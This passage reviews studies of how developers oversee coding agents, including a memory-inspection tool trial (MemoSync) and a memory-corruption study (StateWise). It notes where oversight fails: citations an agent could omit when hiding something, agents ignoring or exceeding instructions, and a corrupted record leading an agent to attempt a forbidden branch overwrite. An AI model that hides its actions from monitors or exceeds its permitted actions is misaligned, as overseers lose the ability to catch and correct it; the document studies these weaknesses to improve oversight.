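| Kept a machine's first-listed status instead of the latest | 4 of 12 |
| Dropped people from a class if they had attended another | 3 of 12 |
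| Merged classes that ran back to back | 1 of 12 |

The refund error contradicts a rule in the brief, and anyone who adds up one member's account can see it. The error in the last row comes from one extra character, "<=" where the code needed "<". Participants were about equally confident in their work in both cases, and they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect survived.

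### Three kinds of oversight

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight that people often conflate. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked, which the study measured with ratings. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as running tests or rereading the requirements. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect.

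A developer in the date bug example could open the specification, run every test, feel certain and still ship the wrong conversion. That developer would have high perceived and behavioural oversight but no effective oversight. Companies that count how often users open a context display, or that report approval rates, are measuring behaviour.

The study traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks with a silent defect:

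| Stage reached | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required checks | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Most participants made some check of the agent's work, but they most often missed errors because their checks were too general. In 23 tasks, they did no more than, for instance, rerun the supplied example or ask the agent to "check" its code. To expose the refund error, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total came to zero. Testing a cancelled charge would have seemed just as careful but would not have revealed the error. In five tasks, the participant misread evidence that was on the screen.

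So most misses were failures to ask the right question, which the VibeTrace test had supplied to its participants.

Participants fixed more silent defects in the second round (18 of 35) than in the first (10 of 36). They were no more likely to make extra checks, but they recognised the defect more often. Seeing their first-round results probably helped, and one participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". In ordinary work, developers don't get a list of the silent defects they missed.

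### What separated the hits from the misses

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Part of this gap must be repair time, since only someone who finds a defect has to fix it. Participants also spent 62 per cent of the time without typing when they resolved the defect, compared with 43 per cent when they didn't. Typing speed and cursor movement did not differ, and neither eye movements nor heart and breathing measurements gave a reliable signal.

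The pauses are consistent with people reading and thinking, though the logs aren't proof of this. If so, a harness that measures attention by keystrokes would classify a developer who is reading as inattentive, and might interrupt them when their attention is most useful.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they were. Sixteen participants caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, out of five, on the one they caught. The ratings were informative only when compared with the same person's usual rating, because someone who always gives a 5 may check less than someone who always gives a 3.

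More skilled programmers resolved more of their silent defects. The six beginners resolved 17 per cent, the 23 intermediate programmers 39 per cent and the seven advanced ones 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. In a study of everyday tasks by He and colleagues, people with more experience of automatic assistants were slightly worse at judging whether the agent's result was right. People evidently don't learn to spot agents' mistakes by using agents a lot, perhaps because they get no feedback when they miss a silent defect.

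A visible failure may sharpen attention for a short time. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came straight after a task that had failed its checks, but only 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent) when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. Even if the 11 tasks were independent, the true rate could be as high as 41 per cent, and one or two more successes would have narrowed the gap considerably. Across the whole study, participants did about equally well before and after a visible failure. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive, and the evidence supports no stronger claim.

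The overall rate of 39 per cent also shouldn't be read as an estimate for professionals. Two thirds of the agent's functions were faulty, which should have made participants more suspicious than a developer whose agent is usually right. But nothing was at stake, and one participant said they would have checked more on a serious task. The functions were also short, while a real change can span many files.

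### What developers do before, during and after a run

Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues help explain why experienced people settle for general checks. Before a run, developers wrote instruction files and lists of forbidden actions, though some used the default settings. Developers then planned the work with the agent, split it into pieces small enough to test separately, and sometimes wrote the few crucial lines themselves.

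The developers did very little supervising while the agent ran. Most never deliberately looked at its reasoning, and those who did mostly skimmed it. They relied on indirect signs of trouble, such as an unusually long run. Many of their tasks finished within a minute, which left little time to watch.

Two of the 17 developers found correcting an agent partway through inefficient and unreliable. One said that the agent "doesn't get back on track" even with the right context, so they stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. These developers' remedy was the one that worked best in the simulated conversations by Laban and colleagues.

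Most of the checking came afterwards. Developers read the changed lines, ran tests or had the agent draw a diagram of how data moved through the code. Unfamiliar code took them longer to understand, and every fix by the agent could mean reviewing everything again. They coped by using four shortcuts:

| Shortcut | How it could fail in the date bug |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a true account of its work | The agent follows its plan faithfully, and the plan says local time |
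| Treat passing tests as proof | The test machine's clock is set to UTC |
| Skim the code and summaries for anything odd | The conversion looks tidy and relevant |
| Trust the agent in unfamiliar territory | A developer new to the project has nothing to compare it with |

One developer gave two agents the same prompt and felt safer when they agreed, but both agents could be wrong if they had read the same outdated specification.

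These shortcuts are reasonable when there is too much to read, and they presumably work most of the time, but they fail on silent defects. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* said they assumed the solution was correct because the tests had passed, despite the warning in the instructions.

The interviews date from July and August 2025, and agents now take on much longer jobs. A year later, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026). Of these, 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when necessary. Monitoring may have become more common as runs have grown longer, but some respondents who said they watched could have meant only an occasional glance. The most common reason for stepping in was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction (65 per cent). More than a third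 often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused.

When reviewing code, 63 per cent of respondents compared it with the requirements, 56 per cent inspected the changed lines and 38 per cent relied on automated tests. About half found it hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up. The sample is self-selected, and Wu and colleagues discarded nearly two thirds of the submissions, many because they were completed implausibly fast.

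Comparing code with the requirements would have exposed all six silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, where the requirements were correct. The date bug would pass this check because the requirements themselves are wrong and the agent's code matches them.

### When a false premise is easier to see than faulty code

A context display shows the premise an agent is working from. The participants in *Looks Fine to Me* reviewed code, so their results don't show whether people would do better with the context behind that code. That depends on whether they read a sentence stating a false premise, know the truth, and notice that the two conflict.

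Programmers can misjudge even short statements about code. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) showed 86 Python programmers small functions, each with an assertion. An assertion is a line of code stating something that must be true of the function's result. Participants accepted 74 per cent of the correct assertions but spotted only 49 per cent of the incorrect ones, and were equally confident in both cases. Programming experience did not predict accuracy, although it did in *Looks Fine to Me*.

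Some errors were much easier to spot than others. For a function that lists the elements two lists share, only 10 per cent of participants spotted the incorrect assertion, which went wrong when an element appeared twice in one list. For another function, 75 per cent spotted the error. That assertion lacked a requirement that the documentation stated outright, so the ten programmers in a follow-up could compare the two texts phrase by phrase. An error such as "dates are in local time" is also easier to spot, as long as the reader has "dates are in UTC" to compare it with.

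Written explanations of the assertions did not help overall. With incomplete explanations, people were less accurate than with complete ones and more confident than with none. A context display that replaces each document with a short description runs the same risk. For example, the description "Specification of date formats" is accurate but omits the one sentence in the document that matters.

False alarms would also be a problem, because participants rejected 26 per cent of the correct assertions. If developers made errors at the same rates when checking 1,000 documents, 20 of which were wrong, they would reject 10 of the wrong ones and about 256 correct ones. In practice they would probably reject fewer documents, because developers expect most documents to be right, whereas about half of the assertions in the experiment were wrong. But that expectation would also make them miss more of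 the wrong ones.

Expectations also affect what reviewers look for, and few developers expect a specification to be false. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), an eye-tracking study of code review, 12 participants changed their criteria when code was labeled as AI-written. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors and more problems with quality or consistency.

People can miss a false premise even when they know the truth. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", although many of them know that the story is about Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) reviews this effect. In the original experiments by Erickson and Mattson, people who knew the relevant facts accepted the false premise 52.3 per cent of the time. The rate fell to 26.5 per cent when the sentence began with Moses and people had to judge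 it true or false. The effect disappeared when the name was Nixon, who has nothing to do with the story. In the paper's new experiments, with 914 participants, paying for correct answers reduced the effect only slightly.

Local time and UTC are about as closely related as Moses and Noah. Both are normal ways to store a date, so a developer skimming the specification to see what it covers could easily miss the error. The experiments suggest stating the claim first, then asking the developer to judge it: "Stored dates are in local time. True or false?"

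A rough comparison shows how much depends on the display. Let s be the chance that a developer who knows about UTC reads the false sentence, n the chance that they then notice the conflict, and m the chance that the same developer would notice the error in the code. Reading the context is the better check when

s × n > m.

In the Moses experiments, n was about 48 per cent for people reading for another purpose and 74 per cent for people asked directly. *Looks Fine to Me* puts m at 39 per cent for people who had the correct requirements in front of them. If the developer is certain to read the sentence, inspecting the context is more likely to catch the error than code review at either value of n. If they read only half of the specification, s × n falls to between 24 and 37 per cent, and code review is more likely to catch it. These figures come from trivia questions and short functions, so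 they can't settle which method works better on real projects. They do suggest that a display has to draw the developer's attention to the doubtful sentence, not just include it somewhere in 2,250 words.

### Errors that the context does not show

Reading the requirements in the context would have revealed none of the six silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me*, because the brief was right and only the code was wrong. Many everyday failures are like this. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. A model labelled the causes, some episodes with more than one:

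| Cause | Share of episodes | What a context display could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't follow a clear instruction | 36% | The correct instruction, and no sign of trouble |
| Unclear from the log | 27% | Unknown |
| The request was vague or inconsistent | 15% | The gap, if the user rereads their own words |
| The agent acted before it had looked at enough of the project | 11% | Only that something is missing |
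| The agent went beyond the request | 9% | Nothing wrong in the request |
| The agent lost track of earlier context | 4% | Possibly that compaction removed it |
| The agent's habits overrode an instruction | 2% | The correct instruction, and no sign of trouble |

The labels are approximate, since the model agreed with human experts on the cause in 72 per cent of a test sample. No category covers false documents, but they could still be common, because the analysis includes only failures that developers noticed and complained about. It would have missed the date bug, for example. Still, in well over a third of the episodes, the display would have shown a correct instruction that the agent then disregarded.

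Developers can also find it hard to notice when an agent subtly misreads a correct specification. Suppose an up-to-date specification includes the line "dates are stored in UTC and shown in local time", but the agent treats the stored dates as local. A developer who checks the specification will be reassured, because every sentence in it is true. The mistake is in the code and in the agent's reasoning, which the tool may hide. A test with a user in Chicago would catch it far more reliably than reading would.

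A missing file is hard to notice for a different reason. If the correct information about UTC is in a migration note that the agent never opened, nothing on the display is false, and the developer has to notice that the note is missing. Someone who knows the project well may wonder why it isn't on the list of files read, but most people check what is in front of them. The harness could help by listing unread files that are closely connected to the code the agent is changing, because recognising a relevant file by name is much easier than working out which file is missing.

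## A controlled trial of showing and editing an agent's memory

*MemoSync* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports the most direct test so far of letting developers see and change part of an agent's context. The paper introduces a tool for inspecting and editing a coding agent's stored memory. A trial with 132 people compared the tool with two ordinary ways of managing memory.

MemoSync covers only stored memory, which it keeps as short items such as "Prices are stored as integer cents, never floats". It doesn't list the documents, source files or command output in the context. In the date bug, the false claim would appear in MemoSync only after a model had turned it into a memory item. Memory Sandbox, the earlier chat program, let users edit every message, but it was published without a user study.

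### Monitoring and control

Zhang and colleagues began by interviewing 12 developers who regularly used coding agents on several projects. Each brought the conversation logs and instruction files from a recent project. Eleven said they rarely read these files in full once they had grown, and that they couldn't tell which rules the agent followed. One opened Codex's stored memories during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many about details of past runs. Ten usually checked the agent's memory only when a result was wrong.

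Seven of the 12 developers had tried asking the agent to repeat what it remembered, but this relies on the agent to report its memory accurately. Another developer noticed that a reply broke a stored rule and asked the agent why. It apologised, promised to fix the problem, and made the same mistake again. All 12 wanted the agent to ask before it wrote to memory and to point out outdated or conflicting entries.

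Zhang and colleagues explain these problems with a distinction that the psychologists Nelson and Narens drew for human memory. Monitoring means judging what your memory contains, and control means acting on that judgement. For example, *When to look at maps in navigation*, a paper on how people learn their surroundings, reviews evidence that learners spend more time on items they find difficult. Control depends on monitoring, so a student who wrongly believes they know a chapter won't reread it.

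The developer judges what should be in a coding agent's memory, but the agent stores and retrieves it. A developer who wrongly believes that the agent has the information about UTC has no reason to mention it, even if the memory is easy to edit.

### What MemoSync does in each turn

MemoSync involves the developer at four points:

| Stage | What MemoSync shows | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
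| Reviewing memory | New items proposed from the conversation, useful items from other projects, and entries that look outdated, duplicated or contradictory | Approve, edit or reject each change, and set its scope |
| Selecting items for the turn | The items about to enter the context, each with its expected use | Add or remove items |
| While the agent works | A citation wherever the agent reports acting on an item | Stop the run, write a correction and continue |
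| After the turn | A verdict on whether each item shaped the work, was violated, did not apply or had no visible effect | Look at the evidence, and make an item compulsory next time |

An item's scope can be the current session, the project or all of the developer's work. If an item comes from another project, a model first rewrites it as a general principle and then adapts it to the new project. The developer sees all three versions before approving it.

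Zhang and colleagues illustrate the process with an online shop that is adding a second payment provider. One memory item is an instruction to calculate order totals on the server from stored prices. During the run, the agent cites this item but writes that it is reading the total from the customer's request. The developer hovers over the citation, notices the contradiction, stops the run and types a correction. In the next turn, the agent charges 12.5 for an order of $12.50, although another item requires amounts in whole cents. The audit reports this violation and shows the offending line.

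The audit is a separate model pass over the whole exchange, run in a copy of the conversation. It can catch violations that the agent didn't cite, and its output stays out of the main context. But the audit checks whether the agent followed each item, not whether the item is true. If the memory wrongly lists dates as being in local time and the agent converts them accordingly, the audit will mark the item as having shaped the work, which looks like success.

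MemoSync is more likely to expose the date error when it proposes or selects the item. The developer would then see one short sentence, "Dates are in local time", possibly with the expected use "convert before grouping orders by day". That is much easier to judge than a 2,250-word specification. The model pass that looks for outdated entries can also read the project's files, so it might find the conflict itself.

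However, MemoSync proposes new items only when the user sends a message, so in the date bug, the user could review the false claim only at the second request, after the agent had written the code. MemoSync could still keep the error out of later sessions, but it would not have prevented the first wrong fix.

### The trial

Zhang and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for finding research volunteers. All had used at least one AI coding assistant. The participants built two websites, one for renting apartments and one for renting cars, with two sessions on each. In the second session, they added features to the code from the first. Half of each group was meant to start with the apartment site and half with the car site. The projects had enough in common for lessons from one to help with the other. The whole study took a median of 131 minutes.

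Every participant used Claude Code running the model DeepSeek V4 Flash. There were 44 people in each of three groups:

- In the MemoSync group, participants used the full tool.
- In the automatic group, the agent managed up to 50 memory entries without asking. Participants could read a summary and ask for changes in plain language, but they couldn't edit an entry directly.
- In the file group, participants and the agent shared a Markdown text file that either could edit. The harness put the whole file into the context at the start of every turn.

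Participants couldn't copy the task description into the chat, so they had to explain the requirements in their own words. After each session they answered questions about every item in the agent's memory. The study used these answers, the system logs and the finished code to calculate three measures:

- Memory alignment is how closely the agent's stored memory matched what the participant wanted it to store.
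- Monitoring accuracy is how closely the participant's belief about the stored memory matched what was there.
- Control accuracy is how fully the finished code reflected what the participant wanted the agent to remember.

Each measure has one score for an item's content and another for its scope. These are the main results, as averages:

| | MemoSync | Automatic | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
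| Memory alignment, content | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Monitoring accuracy, content | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Monitoring actions per person | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Control actions per person | 25.3 | Under 1 | Under 1 |

The tasks were worth 30 points in total, so MemoSync users earned about 3.6 points more than the automatic group and 2.6 more than the file group, which are substantial differences for a two-hour study. A randomly chosen MemoSync user would score higher than a randomly chosen member of the automatic group about 84 per cent of the time, and higher than a member of the file group about 75 per cent of the time, counting ties as half.

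The agent alone, with no accumulated memory, had scored about 50 per cent in ten earlier trials, so people with automatic memory did no better than the agent did without them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this comparison statistically, but it resembles the earlier finding that adding a human often does not improve on the AI alone. Only the MemoSync group scored clearly higher than the agent alone.

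The alignment results are less clear than the task scores. On Zhang and colleagues' primary measure, which combines content and scope, MemoSync users scored 69.0 per cent and the file group 50.0 per cent, but MemoSync's lead over the automatic group could have been due to chance (p = 0.101).

MemoSync users each made about 96 monitoring and control actions, or roughly one every 80 seconds of the study. Monitoring actions included opening the memory panel or expanding an item, and control actions included approving a proposal or changing its scope. The study found no difference between the groups in task time or in how demanding people rated the monitoring and control. A further test ruled out a workload difference of half a standard deviation or more, but not a smaller one. People can also work harder without feeling that they do, as the experiment with vibrating motors showed.

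MemoSync didn't use more tokens either, despite its extra model passes. It averaged 16.9 million per person, compared with 24.0 million for automatic memory and 20.9 million for the shared file. Most of these tokens were cheap cache reads.

### Did knowing matter more than editing?

To find out why MemoSync improved alignment, Zhang and colleagues ran a mediation analysis. This method divides the difference between two groups into parts that pass through intermediate measures and a part that doesn't:

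total difference = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + c′

Here a₁ is MemoSync's effect on monitoring accuracy, and b₁ is how much alignment rose with each extra point of monitoring accuracy. The terms a₂ and b₂ are the same measures for control accuracy, and c′ is MemoSync's remaining effect on alignment. The analysis covered 123 people, leaving out nine who had never specified what they wanted the agent to remember.

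| Part of MemoSync's lead in alignment (percentage points) | Over automatic memory | Over the shared file |
|---|---|---|
| Through monitoring accuracy | +11.0 | +20.2 |
| Through control accuracy | −1.14 | −0.67 |
| Through neither | +1.85 | +4.76 |
| Total | +11.7 | +24.3 |

Monitoring accuracy accounted for nearly all of the lead. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is knowing what the agent remembers, and that people can usually get the result they want once they know. This is plausible, but the analysis supports it only weakly.

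Control accuracy was at least 89.9 per cent in every group, so it varied too little to explain much of a difference. It also describes the finished code, not how freely participants could edit the memory. The trial had no group that could see the items but not change them, so it did not compare viewing with editing.

Editing may also help developers know what is in the agent's memory. A developer who has approved an item and chosen its scope will probably remember that it exists. If so, removing the approval step would also lower monitoring accuracy, and the analysis would have attributed to monitoring a benefit that came from control.

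Zhang and colleagues assigned people to a tool, but they couldn't assign them a level of monitoring accuracy. Careful people may both know the memory better and keep it closer to what they want, whichever tool they use. *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) explains that randomising a treatment doesn't remove this kind of problem for the intermediate measure. The small remainder in the table also doesn't prove that MemoSync worked only through people's knowledge. According to *Testing Full Mediation of Treatment Effects and the Identifiability of Causal Mechanisms* (2026), even finding no remaining effect wouldn't establish this by itself. The comparison with automatic memory is also fragile, since its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 21.5 points.

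The questionnaire may make the link between knowledge and alignment look stronger than it is. Participants saw each stored item and rated from 1 to 5 how closely it matched what they wanted and how completely they believed the agent remembered it. The agent had stored every item shown, so the correct answer to the second question was always 5. Someone who answered 5 throughout would have scored 100 per cent for content on both measures. Attention checks should have removed people who didn't read the questions, but not those who read them and tended to give high ratings.

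Questions about scope were harder because the right answer varied from item to item. MemoSync users scored 76.2 per cent for monitoring accuracy on these questions and the automatic group scored 70.5 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

The questionnaire also left out anything the agent had failed to store, so a memory with three correct items and ten missing ones could have scored perfectly for alignment. MemoSync users had already approved many of the items, so they were likely to say later that they wanted them.

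A different measure avoids some of these problems. Participants rated on a five-point scale how far the agent had applied each item in its code, and a model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rated the same thing from the code. The two ratings differed by an average of 0.19 with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the shared file. MemoSync users therefore judged more accurately whether the agent had followed their rules. The differences are small in absolute terms because the agent followed most items in every group, leaving few violations to notice.

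### Why the editable file did worst

The file group could read and change every word of the agent's memory, but they knew the least about its contents. They looked at the memory about twice per session and rarely edited it; the reported ratios imply about one logged control action for every four people across all four sessions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people lost track as the file grew, especially because the agent was also adding to it. This fits the interviews, in which developers had stopped reading their own instruction files. One participant in the later field study had a file of more than 2,000 lines, and being able to edit a file like that doesn't help much if you don't know which line is wrong.

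The automatic group had less control than the file group, but they had a short summary to read and knew the memory better. Their task scores were lower, though. The agent seems to benefit from more detail than its user wants to read. According to Zhang and colleagues, the file group probably scored higher because the file kept technical details that helped with the next session, while the automatic system's summaries and 50-entry limit discarded them.

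MemoSync deals with this by giving each item a short summary for the developer and a longer description that the agent loads when necessary. This is a sensible compromise, but any summary may leave out the one statement that is wrong. For oversight, every statement that affects what the agent does should be in the part that people read.

### A week of ordinary work

After the trial, nine developers used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. Zhang and colleagues asked them to spend at least two hours with it, gave them free use of the models, and interviewed them at the end.

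Some developers mostly inspected the memory before deciding whether to step in, while others mostly edited it. One developer stopped the agent as soon as it cited an incorrect item, a mistake they said would have been hard to find in the long logs of their previous tools. Another left the agent working while they wrote a paper, and came back to an audit showing that it had ignored a memory item, which they said they would previously have missed. These are good examples of useful oversight, but the study didn't count how often developers caught errors this way or how many they missed.

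In the second half of their recorded activity, six of the nine participants gave the agent a larger share of the work and let it run for longer stretches. One said they had gradually gained the confidence to delegate complex tasks because the agent followed their requirements better. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether MemoSync caused the change. That participant's confidence may have been justified, but people also delegate more as they get used to a tool, and free use of the models gave participants little reason to hold back.

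Several participants wanted fewer confirmations. Two wanted the agent to start immediately on simple instructions. A third wanted stated naming-style preferences to go directly into memory, and a fourth wanted the system to correct any violation it found without waiting for approval. Some of the checks felt unnecessary after only a week, which is a concern because people tend to pay less attention to repeated prompts.

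Dropping the confirmation for naming styles, such as "use camelCase", seems safe, since the user has just said what they want. But if the agent has taken a claim from a document, such as "dates are in local time", someone who knows the project should confirm it before it goes into memory. MemoSync could use each item's source to decide whether it needs confirmation, without relying on the model to judge how important the item is.

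### From better websites to oversight

The trial provides good evidence that MemoSync as a whole improved the work, but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show which part was responsible. MemoSync users received proposed items, a selection for each turn, citations, a stop control and an audit, and the other groups had none of these.

They already had an advantage in the first session, when there was little memory to carry over. The proposals and expected uses may have helped people state the requirements more fully, or the extra model passes may have improved the code with little human help. A fourth group, in which MemoSync approved its own proposals, would have tested the second explanation. If that group had also scored 60 per cent, the improvement would have come from automation rather than oversight.

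The scoring is a smaller concern. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the websites using the tasks and test procedure from FullStack-Bench, a benchmark introduced in *FullStack-Agent* (Lu, Ren and colleagues, 2026). Four volunteers checked 200 results of each kind from the benchmark's original judges and agreed with 90.5 per cent for the visible website, 94.0 per cent for the server and 97.5 per cent for the database. Those figures are for other models, but the new judge's errors should affect all three groups in much the same way, so they are unlikely to account for a gap of 9 to 12 percentage points.

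A more serious difficulty is that the system helps determine what its overseer sees. A model proposes the items, selects the ones relevant to the turn and describes their expected use. Zhang and colleagues note that people who rely on automated aids tend to miss whatever the aid doesn't flag, and they recommend showing which items the model left out and why. They also warn that a developer could be blamed for approving a decision that the agent had largely shaped.

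The citations have a similar weakness, since they appear only when the agent chooses to write them. An agent that misunderstood a rule might cite it and reveal the mistake, as in the payment example, but one that was hiding something could leave the citation out. The developer would then depend on an audit by a model working from the same conversation. The trial didn't involve an agent that was hiding something, and it measured the quality of two websites and people's agreement with the stored memory, so it can't be used to estimate how much harm MemoSync would prevent.

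Results from another new display give a reason for caution. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking the work of a web-browsing agent. Their final design showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, which is close to what a good context display would do. Twelve participants found errors faster with it than with the original display (Hedges' g = −0.65, where negative means less time), but were hardly more accurate (g = 0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right (g = 0.85).

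The trial had only 12 participants, so none of these figures is precise. MemoSync's tidy lists could also make users feel that someone has checked the assumptions in them. In an earlier part of the same research, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. A trial without planted errors wouldn't reveal whether the lists have the same effect.

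### The missing experiment

An experiment on oversight should put an error in the context and test whether people catch it before it does damage. Peng, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for the agent's side of the problem in *StateWise*. They gave a coding agent 150 tasks and changed one relevant record in its stored memory. In one example, the record wrongly listed a code branch as unprotected, so the agent tried to overwrite the branch's history, which the project's rules forbade.

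| State of the memory record | Tasks completed correctly and safely | Tasks with an unsafe action |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80.7% | 0% |
| Wrong | 38.7% | 42.7% |
| Removed | 45.3% | 9.3% |
| Wrong, then checked and repaired by StateWise | 93.3% | 0% |

So one false item can do a lot of harm. Removing it prevented most of the unsafe actions but barely helped the agent complete its tasks, because the agent still lacked the true information. This supports the earlier advice to handle the date bug by both deleting the specification and stating that dates are in UTC.

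StateWise removes or changes one record at a time, has the agent plan again, and treats the record as important if the proposed action changes. It then checks facts against the project's files and asks the developer only about what the files can't settle, such as what the developer intended. This could be a good way to decide which records to show people. But Peng and colleagues simulated the developers' answers, so the results don't show whether a busy person would answer correctly.

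Existing studies each contain part of the experiment that is needed:

| Study | Where the errors were | Who had to deal with them | What the study varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissanayake and colleagues | The agent's code | 36 people | Whether the code was correct, silently wrong or visibly wrong |
| Yan and colleagues | Recorded agent runs | 20 people | The display |
| He and colleagues | The agent's plans | 248 people | Involvement in planning and in execution, separately |
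| Peng and colleagues | Stored memory | Simulated developers | The memory record and how the system handled it |
| Zhang and colleagues | None planted | 132 people | The whole memory tool |

None of them planted false context and then followed real developers for weeks. Dhanorkar and colleagues criticize research on AI oversight more broadly, describing most of it as either conceptual or limited to artificial checking tasks with indirect measures.

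A better trial would vary the display and the right to edit separately:

| | Can only type corrections | Can also delete and rewrite items |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent screen | Group A | Group B |
| Display of the items in the context | Group C | Group D |

Comparing groups C and D with A and B would measure the effect of the display, and comparing B and D with A and C would measure the effect of editing. Group B would need a way to request an edit without seeing a list, such as telling the harness to forget a named document.

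The developers would work on their own projects for about eight weeks. Roughly once a week, the researchers would plant an item such as an outdated specification, a false record of what the agent may change, or a hostile instruction in a document. Sometimes they would instead remove a correct rule, as compaction can. The developers would know that this might happen but not when, and the harness would hold back the affected changes so that no planted error reached a real product.

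The main outcome would be how often developers stopped the error before the agent acted on it. The researchers should also record how often developers removed correct items, how long they spent checking, and whether they caught fewer errors in the last weeks than in the first. In some runs, the agent should ignore a correct item without saying so, because a context display can't show that kind of failure.

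Sixty people could be enough for such a trial. Suppose that people catch 40 per cent of the planted errors without the display and 60 per cent with it. Detecting that difference with the usual 80 per cent probability takes about 97 independent observations on each side. Eight observations from the same person give less information than eight from different people. If each person contributes eight observations with a correlation of 0.2, the number needed rises by a factor of 1 + (8 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.4, to about 233 on each side, or 30 people.

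Testing whether editing helps more when people also have the display would need about four times as many participants, or 240 developers for eight weeks, if the effect were the same size. A company that makes a widely used coding agent could recruit that many, and its harness already controls both the display and the edits.
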